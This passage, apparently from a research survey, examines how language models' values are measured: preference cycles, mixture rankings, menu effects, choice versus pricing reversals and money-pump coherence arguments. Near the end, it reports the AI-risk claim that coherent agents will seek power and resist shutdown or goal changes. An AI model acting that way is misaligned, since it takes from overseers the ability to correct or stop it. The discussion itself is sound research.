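Sampling error alone would make the deficit positive, so Chawla and colleagues compared it with a null model in which an item's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their average win rates and never falls as that gap widens in its favor. They fitted the best curve of this kind, without assuming a formula such as Bradley–Terry, and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of comparisons as the real one. The real deficits were significantly larger than the simulated ones.

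The excess varied a lot. In the car dilemma, the median excess over the eight conditions was 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 points, but still statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each component k has a weight π, a score s for every item, and a rate α at which it ignores the scores and tosses a coin:

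P(i beats j) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(s(k,i) − s(k,j))))], where the sum runs over the components k.

The coin toss accounts for responses that describe the choice as random, which some models give in moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues counted the rankings with exp(−Σ π ln π), where π is a component's weight. This gives 2 for two equally weighted components and about 1.4 for a 90:10 split.

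| Model | Car dilemma | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| People | 2.6 | – | – | – |

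The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, so their counts are unreliable. Of the other 24 fits to models, 15 showed clearly more than one ranking. The two counts of 4.9 are also doubtful because they are close to the maximum of five. In tests on simulated data, the method worked well with up to four components but less well with five.

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemma and half-lives. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, even though most models had several rankings on both tasks.

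The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit. For Gemma 4 31B, the fit produced a single ranking that favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The human votes split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's (correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third, with 15%, had almost no relation to Gemma 4's. Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matched neither of the two larger human ones. One of Gemma 3's rankings favored sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

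Several rankings also appeared in tasks with correct answers, so they do not necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three rankings of cities by population. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors are concentrated on particular cities. The rankings in the car dilemma could partly reflect similar confusion about particular people, but that dilemma has no answer key to check them against.

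### One ranking with uneven noise

The test by Chawla and colleagues rejects only models in which the noise has the same distribution for every option. They conclude from it that no single ranking can explain these choices, and they count the Thurstonian fit by Mazeika and colleagues among the methods that assume one. But that fit gives each option its own variance, which is enough to break strong transitivity.

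Suppose the mean utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. The Thurstonian formula gives:

P(A beats B) = Φ(1 / √0.02) ≈ 1.00

P(B beats C) = Φ(1 / √16.01) ≈ 0.60

P(A beats C) = Φ(2 / √16.01) ≈ 0.69

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C almost every time, so the shortfall is about 31 points. It arises because C's value varies a great deal. The utilities still have one fixed order of means, and the majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. Denver may be similar. A Thurstonian model could give it a large variance instead of adding rankings, though a normal distribution would fit two widely separated positions only roughly.

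The example satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the less frequent of the other two wins. He and Natenzon (2023) proved that choice probabilities meet this condition exactly when they can be modelled as depending on the utility difference divided by a distance between the options. Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model has this form, so a violation of moderate or weak stochastic transitivity would count against it, but a violation of strong stochastic transitivity alone would not.

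GPT-OSS 20B's cycle in the car dilemma violates the weak form of stochastic transitivity, so it is the right kind of evidence for several rankings. But it is one triad out of 19,600, chosen as an illustration, and the significance tests concern the strong form. Chawla and colleagues also did not compare their mixture with the obvious alternative, a single ranking with a separate variance for each item.

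Their own results suggest that something other than switching between rankings causes many of the violations. In the car dilemma, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking but an excess deficit of 3.3 points, while GPT-OSS 20B had nearly four rankings and an excess of 2.6. OLMo 3 7B had one ranking of half-lives and an excess of 7.7 points. A mixture with a single component cannot explain such cases, though uneven noise could.

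The term "random utility model" has two meanings. Chawla and colleagues use it for a fixed score plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option. In economics, it refers more broadly to any model based on a probability distribution over strict rankings (*Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, 2022), so a mixture of rankings is a random utility model in that sense.

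| Assumption about the utilities | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Independent draws with the same noise for every option, as in Bradley–Terry | Any violation of the strong form |
| Independent normal draws with different variances, as in Mazeika and colleagues' fit | Any cycle in the majority choices |
| Draws with any joint distribution, which is equivalent to any mixture of rankings | Any cycle whose three rates average more than two-thirds |

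Even independent utility draws can produce a cycle if they are not normally distributed. Suppose A's utility is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, with each value equally likely. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. One could correctly describe this chooser either as having noisy utilities or as switching between rankings.

### Rankings that differ between prompts

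Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each wording and order, but they fitted the mixture, which has no term for wording or order, to answers pooled over all eight conditions. If a model ranked the jokes one way in the role of a professional comedian and another way without that role, the fitted mixture could include two rankings even if the model never switched between them under the same prompt.

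Pooling makes a mixture of rankings more likely to fit. Wasson and colleagues explain that an average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so pooling never destroys a fit, though it can create one. For example, the always-first model can produce two opposite cycles. No mixture fits either cycle, but their average is 50% for every pair, which a mixture fits easily.

Without pooling, a mixture of rankings explained none of the 24 sets of moral choices that contained a cycle. With seven principles, choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even if no mixture fits them, so Wasson and colleagues checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce the probabilities in each set of 21 choices. The 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single ranking, so none of them contained a cycle.

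This test is much stricter than Chawla and colleagues' because a mixture must reproduce all 21 probabilities almost exactly, rather than just predict better than a single ranking. Position bias could also have caused some of the failures. Still, there is much stronger evidence that rankings differ between prompts than that a model switches rankings when it receives the same prompt again.

Written reasoning could produce the second kind of switching, because its content varies between samples. In a car dilemma, the model might focus on age in one reply and on who was crossing illegally in another. Wasson and colleagues' models answered without reasoning, so their study could not have detected this. In Chawla and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B all reasoned before answering, and 11 of the 12 fits for these models had more than one ranking. But all four fits for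 Qwen 2.5 14B, which is not a reasoning model, also had more than one.

Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for themes in the reasoning text that match the rankings, or for corresponding patterns inside the network. They have done neither, and they make no claim about the mechanism. They say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

### Different attributes for different pairs

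The best evidence for the third explanation comes from Song and colleagues, who gave 20 models the same five sets of gambles as in their earlier study. They found many more violations this time, partly because they read the token probabilities directly and counted every violation, however small. Tuned models satisfied the weak form in an average of 24.4 out of 30 tests, and base models in 19.9.

Tversky's rule predicts cycles in one direction, in which the model chooses the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between gambles further apart. If the cycles came only from random near-ties, the two directions should be about equally common. Song and colleagues found 330 cycles in 6,000 triads, and 222 ran in the predicted direction. Qwen 3 30B produced 54 of the 222, but without it the predicted cycles still outnumber the others by at least 168 to 108.

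Fourteen models produced more cycles in the predicted direction, five produced more in the opposite direction, and one produced none. Most of the cycles must have been weak, because the choices fitted a mixture of rankings more often than they satisfied the weak form. A suitable mixture could produce a cycle in either direction, so the results are compatible with Tversky's rule but don't establish that the models follow it. Song and colleagues make no claim about the process behind the choices.

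### Testing whether a model keeps to one ranking

Pairwise win rates alone cannot identify the rankings behind them. A model that uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair. So does a model that splits its choices evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each component of their mixture follows a Bradley–Terry model, but their data are still only win counts for each pair.

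A more direct test would be to ask for all three comparisons in one reply. Suppose a model had the three rankings from Condorcet's example. If it chose one at the start of each reply, its answers within a reply would never form a cycle. If it drew a new ranking for each question, its answers would form a cycle a third of the time.

In a related experiment, Song and colleagues showed each of 12 models its ten most recent choices before every new choice between gambles. The average number of tests out of 30 that satisfied the weak form fell from 22.7 to 11.1, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. A model that worked out a ranking from its earlier choices and kept to it should have become more consistent. The order of the questions also affected the results. For Llama 2 13B Base, the number of tests that fitted a mixture ranged from 0 to 30 across ten random orders.

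These models did not settle on one ranking when they could see their earlier choices. But nine of the 12 have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and all 12 answered without reasoning. A larger model that reasons first might notice a conflict with its earlier choices and correct it.

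## Measuring a model's values when the menu changes the answer

To measure a language model's values, researchers usually show it two outcomes or principles at a time, make it choose one, and fit a score to each item. These choices don't show whether the model would rank the items the same way if they appeared on a longer list, if it had to put a price on them, or if its work could bring one of them about. Readers who take the resulting ranking as a description of the model, as many do, are assuming that it would.

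A close fit to the original choices doesn't establish that the fitted utilities would predict choices in other formats. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utility fit on choices they had left out of it, but those were also forced choices between two outcomes. Newer studies change the format. Some use moral or political options, but others use hotel rooms, gambles or medical cases, which give less direct evidence about values.

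### Changing the available answers

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, family and politics. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson describes putting its questions to Google's PaLM models in 2022. One question asks how important family is, with answers from "very important" to "not at all important". In Johnson's example, "very important" gets 84% of the probability and "not very important" gets 7%. When "not at all important" is removed, those shares change to 75% and 15%, although the removed answer had received hardly any probability.

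The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, which violates IIA. The example also violates regularity, because putting the unpopular answer back raises "very important" from 75% to 84%. It is only an illustration, though. The 84% matches PaLM's measured answer to this question, but Johnson writes only that the figure "might drop" to 75%. Johnson reports that models violated IIA repeatedly but gives no rate, and those models are long out of service.

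The wording of the answers also affected the models' choices. Regardless of the question, the models favoured "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and gave almost no probability to some answers containing "rather". Johnson corrected for this by measuring how much probability each answer received without a real question, dividing the answer's probability on the real question by that amount, and rescaling. The correction roughly halved the probability of "very important" on the question about religion.

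The raw figure describes what a user who asks the question would see, and the corrected figure comes closer to what the question itself contributes to the answer, so neither is simply the right one. If a study publishes only one, readers can't tell how much of a model's apparent religiosity comes from a tendency to choose the word "very".

### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice records a preference even when the model would otherwise answer "both matter equally" or "it depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much this affects the measured values of 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. For each model, they ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways. For the stated ranking, the model compared the values by name, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and a value rose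 when the model chose the action that served it and fell when it chose the other.

When both parts used forced choices, the match between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values by name, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and also rose for most other models. But when they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

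The answers allowed also affected whether more capable models appeared to act more in line with their stated values. Sixteen of the models had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation between these scores and how closely models acted on their stated values was −0.2 (which could easily be chance) when every question forced a choice, and 0.58 when models could give neutral answers when asked about their values.

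Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. That is plausible, but leaving answers out can also change a ranking even if no preference has changed. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and between 48% and 100% of the stated answers were neutral, depending on the model. A model that is neutral 90% of the time gives a definite answer on only about 12 pairs. A value that won its only remaining comparison would then rank above one that won nine out of ten.

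The low correlations in the last condition have the same weakness. Some models answered neutrally in nearly every dilemma, which left too few other choices to rank 16 values, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge. So a correlation near zero in this condition doesn't mean the model acts against its stated values.

A researcher could separate these effects by taking only the pairs on which a model picks a side even when offered neutral options, and comparing those picks with its answers when it is forced to choose. If the answers match, the neutral options have only removed weak preferences. If some reverse, the neutral options have changed the preferences themselves, which is a menu effect.

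Telling a model its own ranking didn't close the gap between that ranking and its choices either. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and consistently did so for the Claude models.

### Making an option better

Anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If a model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar looked for such cycles among outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, on subjects such as politics, human well-being and personal finances.

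The experiment used 100 "ladders" of seven statements each. The middle step is the original outcome, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. In one example from the instructions for writing the ladders, the steps go from a poor generator to an excellent one. Each model compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, half in each order, for about 420,000 questions per model. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps of one ladder beat one fixed statement. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

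On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The six models that ran both with and without reasoning scored as follows:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

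Reasoning helped the GPT models by 17 to 33 points. Elsewhere it made little difference, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from disagreement about which steps are better. Six of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, so even if every mistake fell on a neighbouring pair, the models would have ordered neighbours correctly about 90% of the time.

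The test is unforgiving. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90%, which fails because of a single two-point drop. They therefore also measured how much of each curve's variation a steadily rising or falling curve could explain. The average was 0.932 out of 1, so most curves came close to a steady trend. This figure doesn't show whether the trends went the right way, because falling curves count as well as rising ones.

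Noise alone can cause many failures in a test like this. If a perfectly consistent model had true win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, and gave 20 independent answers at each step, its observed curve would fail about 60% of the time.

The actual models answered at temperature 0 and mostly chose the same option every time, so their answers should have varied much less. But very few stray answers are enough to make a decisive model fail. If a model rejected the lowest three steps and accepted the top four, but one answer in 200 came out the other way, about 38% of its curves would fail, close to the actual average of 40.5%. With one stray answer in 100, 60% would fail. Hosted models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, and written reasoning adds more variation.

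Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Reasoning tends to make answers more variable, yet the GPT models passed much more often when they reasoned, which suggests that some of their failures without reasoning were systematic. Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the pass rate without reasoning ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species. This argument is weaker, because noise is most likely to change an answer when the choice is close, which may happen more often in some subjects than others, and because these two subjects had only three and four ladders.

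A better count would include only drops too large to be chance. Ajayi and colleagues define one that includes a drop only if the confidence intervals of the two neighbouring steps do not overlap. With 20 answers per step, a fall from 20 wins to 19 would no longer count, but a fall from 20 to 13 would.

The ladders themselves could also be at fault. Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 initial ladders, only nine clearly passed on every step, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders that passed two other checks.

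In another respect the test is too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that prefers the fixed statement to all seven steps passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically detectable rise, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one.

### Choosing and pricing

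In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask for more money to sell the second. Psychologists call this preference reversal. No single utility scale can fit both answers, even though each is reasonable by itself.

Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 show the same pattern. In a preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls, the four models chose between two gambles and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each one. Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble and v the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher. The chance that a choice and a pair of prices disagree is:

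disagreement = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices will disagree 59% of the time if they are independent. Some of that disagreement could be chance, since two independent fair coin flips disagree half the time. However the answers are paired, they must disagree at least 45% of the time, which is the difference between the two rates.

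At the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time, and 34.2 points of this were systematic rather than random. At the highest settings, the figures were 30.7% and 27.1. More reasoning therefore removed most of the random disagreement but only about a fifth of the systematic part. In most reversals, the models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, as people tend to do. The models seldom contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could evaluate gambles.

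One explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the amount. The models may also have learned the pattern from accounts of the human experiments. Either way, two researchers could publish opposite rankings of the same outcomes if one asked a model to choose between them and the other asked it what each was worth.

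Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for a similar conflict between two kinds of price. The prompts described an imaginary customer, so the results concern a model's judgement of someone else's tastes. Suppose a model's answers put the most a traveller would pay at 250 dollars for hotel room A and 400 for room B. If A costs 200 dollars and B costs 300, the traveller gains 50 dollars' worth of value from A and 100 from B, so B's price could rise by 50 dollars before the two offers were equally attractive. Ford and colleagues also asked the models for that increase directly, in a separate conversation, and compared the two figures.

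For each of nine customer descriptions, the researchers gave every flight, apartment and hotel room its own dollar value, without assuming anything about how its features combine, and looked for the values that best fitted all the answers. For five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no set of values fitted the answers for any of the nine descriptions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted the answers for four of them. The best fit was typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

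The number of failures is a poor guide to the size of the problem. Qwen had the fewest failures but the largest errors on hotels. This could happen if its answers varied more from call to call, since variation enlarges the errors and makes it harder to rule out chance.

The conflict between the two kinds of question was statistically clear in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the two kinds favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. A shopping assistant would therefore usually recommend the same room whichever kind of question its developer used, but its estimate of how much better that room was could be far off.

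Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price. A traveller on a tight budget could violate this assumption without being inconsistent. The study also had no human comparison group, and people's stated prices depend on the question too.

### Values inferred from medical decisions

A value can also be a trade-off, such as how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one that isn't there. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred this trade-off from the decisions of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The models read case descriptions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability of illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

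If p is the probability of illness, diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed illness. Suppose a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm and p is 30%. The expected loss is then equal to 0.7 false alarms for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling out. A model that defers must be treating deferral as a loss of less than 0.7 false alarms. Yamin and colleagues found the losses that made each model's actual decisions most likely, and also asked each model to state the losses it assigned.

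| Model | Decisions matching its stated costs | Decisions matching its fitted costs | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs described the models' decisions better than the models' own descriptions did, but they had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, and a fit can match that behaviour without capturing any trade-off.

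The prompts for the last column also included the model's own probability estimate. The model had already produced this number from the same case, so it added no new medical information, but the fitted costs still changed substantially. The models deferred less, as if deferral had become more costly relative to a wrong diagnosis. So a model can look almost perfectly consistent within one format and still have different apparent values in another.

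The fitted costs predicted the effects of some changes to the prompt but not others. When the prompt specified which costs to use, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. When the prompt gave the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26, because stating the probability changed the model's apparent costs as well as its information.

The fitting formula, Luce's rule, also assumes that offering the option to defer does not change the odds between the other two decisions. Every prompt offered that option, so the costs may not apply to a hospital that requires a yes or a no.

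### When something depends on the answer

A ranking would matter most for safety if it predicted what a model does when it isn't answering questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the seven models whose utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving people of a certain nationality from a terminal illness.

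Each comparison used two versions of a prompt. In one, the sponsor promised an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. If a model worked harder for outcomes it ranked highly, the pieces it wrote for those outcomes should have won more than half the time.

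| Comparison | Win rate of the version named first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The 51.2% (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%) is consistent with no effect. A larger gap in utility didn't produce a clear effect either, and the result was similar when the models could reason before writing an essay. This result is informative because the other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference.

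The result is strong evidence against the idea that a model will write better to obtain an outcome it ranks highly. It is weaker evidence that the ranking has no influence on behaviour. A conscientious translator would do equally good work for a charity and a car dealer, even while preferring one to the other. The models may also have given little weight to a promise about a sponsor. They did write worse for harmful causes, so the consequences of their work can affect its quality, perhaps because their developers trained them not to assist with harm.

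Other behaviour seems to follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. Giving advice is close to stating a preference, so that agreement is unsurprising. Persistence is closer to the kind of effort that Zhou and Ackerman looked for, so it is the more important exception.

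### Better measurements

A claim about a model's values should be no broader than the test behind it. If a model picks a user's privacy over a stranger's safety in 60% of forced choices, the researcher can report that result. To say that the model values privacy more, the researcher needs to show that the preference holds across other menus and kinds of question.

The menu is the easiest thing to vary. A researcher can repeat some of the pairs with an irrelevant third option, with a decoy for each option, and without any unpopular answer. The comparison should use the odds as well as the ranking, and should average over the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster treat independence of irrelevant alternatives as one of the conditions for reading a model's scores as stable preferences. They also require that the model answer with one of the listed options and show no preference between two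 identical ones. If adding an irrelevant option reverses the order of two values, the researcher can't use the test to rank them.

Evaluators should also ask each question in two versions, one that forces a choice and one that allows "equal" or "depends". The share of neutral answers is itself a finding. Dropping those answers and ranking the rest hides that share and can leave the ranking based on very few comparisons.

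Before counting contradictions, a researcher should work out how many a perfectly consistent model would produce through stray answers alone, given the same number of answers. The ladder test shows how high that count can be. Running each prompt again on a different occasion would show how often stray answers occur, so the researcher would not have to guess the rate.

Measuring a model's values requires at least two kinds of question, such as a choice and a rating or price. If the answers disagree, it is better to publish both and use the one closest to the decision at hand, because averaging them would produce a ranking that describes neither. Someone who wants to know how a model will triage patients should look at its triage decisions, made with the same options and information it will have in use.

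Tests of behaviour need a comparison known to work, such as Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort. Without one, a null result might mean only that the task was too easy or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad.

Running these checks on all 120 pairs of the 16 values in Mahajan and colleagues' study would take 144,000 questions. This assumes three menus per pair and roughly 400 answers per menu, the number needed to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. Ajayi and colleagues asked each model about three times as many questions.

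## Money pumps and the argument that capable agents must be coherent

Preference cycles and menu effects make a model's values harder to measure. Some writers on AI risk expect both to disappear as AI becomes more capable. They argue that an agent with such preferences would waste resources, so a very capable agent will avoid them and act as if it maximises expected utility. An expected utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

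Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, makes the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The cook then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free. The diner accepts each time and ends up with mushroom again and a penny less. Making these trades is a dominated strategy, because keeping the mushroom slice from the start would have left the diner better off in one respect and worse off in none.

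Yudkowsky then applies the idea to machines. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a powerful AI may have some inconsistencies. But if people can't catch it wasting resources, it will look to them as if its preferences are coherent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects the argument, sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) roughly as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
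2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such agents will probably seek power and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

### A cycle that costs 60 dollars

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a money pump that charges a fee at every step. In 1955, an academic is offered a full professorship at 5,000 dollars a year (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars (B) or an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars (C). The academic prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart. The academic therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle much like the one from Tversky's hiring rule.

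| The dean's offer | Why the academic accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | 1,000 dollars more salary | $20 |
| B in exchange for C | Higher rank for 500 dollars less | $40 |
| A in exchange for B | Higher rank for 500 dollars less | $60 |

The academic holds contract A again and has paid 60 dollars. The dean can now offer C once more.

The pump works only if the academic will pay for what they prefer. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. Without this assumption, an agent could keep its cyclic preferences and avoid every pump by refusing to pay.

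### A pump that uses a decoy

A menu effect can also cost an agent money, even if its choices between pairs never form a cycle. Suppose a shopping agent owns phone Y and, in a straight choice, values it 4 dollars more than phone X. When the menu also lists a scratched X at the same price as a new one, the agent values the new X 6 dollars more than Y. A seller can exploit this in two steps:

1. The seller offers a new X in exchange for Y and 5 dollars, and lists the scratched X on the same terms. The agent pays and takes the new X.
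2. The seller withdraws the scratched phone and offers Y in exchange for X and 3 dollars. The agent pays again.

The agent has Y back and 8 dollars less, and the seller can repeat both steps. In general, let g be the agent's preference for Y in a straight choice, measured in dollars, and let d be the amount by which the decoy moves the comparison towards X. The seller can charge anything below d − g for X and anything below g for Y:

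total fees per round < (d − g) + g = d

The pump works only if d is larger than g, so that the decoy reverses the agent's choice. If the decoy only weakens the preference for Y, the agent never makes the first swap. Most of the shifts in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study were harmless in this way, because the added portfolio changed the odds a lot but seldom changed the preferred option. The decoy for the nurse did reverse GPT-4's choice in one order of the candidates, although a hiring task doesn't involve paying to swap.

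This pump exploits a violation of Sen's contraction condition, since the agent chooses X from the longer menu and Y from the shorter one. A test that only counts cycles in pairwise choices would not detect this violation.

### An agent that accepts six offers in ten

Suppose an agent has the academic's cycle but, like a language model whose answers vary, accepts each offer, fee included, only with probability 0.6. If it refuses, the dean makes the same offer again. After three offers, the possible results are:

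| Offers accepted | Probability | Contract held | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | A | $0 |
| 1 | 28.8% | C | $20 |
| 2 | 43.2% | B | $40 |
| 3 | 21.6% | A | $60 |

Because of the randomness, the dean can no longer be sure of completing the circle in three offers, but can keep making offers until it is complete. Each offer brings in 12 dollars on average, and a full round takes an average of five offers instead of three. The chance of completing at least one round within ten offers is about 99%.

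However, a noisy agent loses money even if it has no cycle. Suppose an agent prefers C to A but chooses inconsistently. When offered a swap, it pays 20 dollars to move from A to C 60% of the time and 20 dollars to move back 40% of the time. The dean needs 4.17 offers on average (1/0.6 + 1/0.4) to move it there and back and collect both fees, so he or she earns 9.60 dollars per offer. The dean therefore earns only a quarter more from the cycle than from the noise. An experimenter who takes money from a language model has not shown that its preferences are cyclical unless it loses more than a noisy chooser without a cycle would.

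At temperature zero, the agent with consistent preferences moves to C, stays there and pays nothing more. The agent with cyclical preferences now accepts every offer, so removing the randomness from its choices makes it easier to exploit.

A cycle with rates of 0.6 can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and the losses then depend on how often the agent changes its ranking. If it draws a new ranking for each offer, it loses the amounts shown in the table. If it draws one at the start and keeps it, the pump fails. With the ranking A, B, C, it refuses to leave A. With B, C, A, it pays two fees to reach B and stops, and with C, A, B, it pays one fee to reach C and stops. In each case it ends with its favourite and never pays for something it already had.

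### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

The academic in the dean's office considers each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that they know all three offers in advance, and that only the last one carries a fee. They can then reason backwards. Once they held B, they would pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they take C, refuse B and avoid the loss.

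Gustafsson answers with the Upfront Money Pump, which works on an agent that looks ahead. In the dean's office, it would go like this:

1. The dean asks for 20 dollars to leave contract A alone.
2. If the academic refuses to pay, the dean offers B in exchange for A.
3. If the academic also refuses B, the dean offers C in exchange for A.

The academic knows all of this from the start. At the last step they would take C, since they prefer it to A. The step before is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So refusing to pay at the start means ending up with B. The academic prefers A with 20 dollars less to B, so they pay to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing everything.

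The academic could try to avoid the pump by planning to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that the academic still prefers C to A at the last step, so keeping to the plan means acting against that preference. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the academic has avoided the pump by giving up the cyclic preferences, which Gustafsson counts as a success for the money-pump argument.

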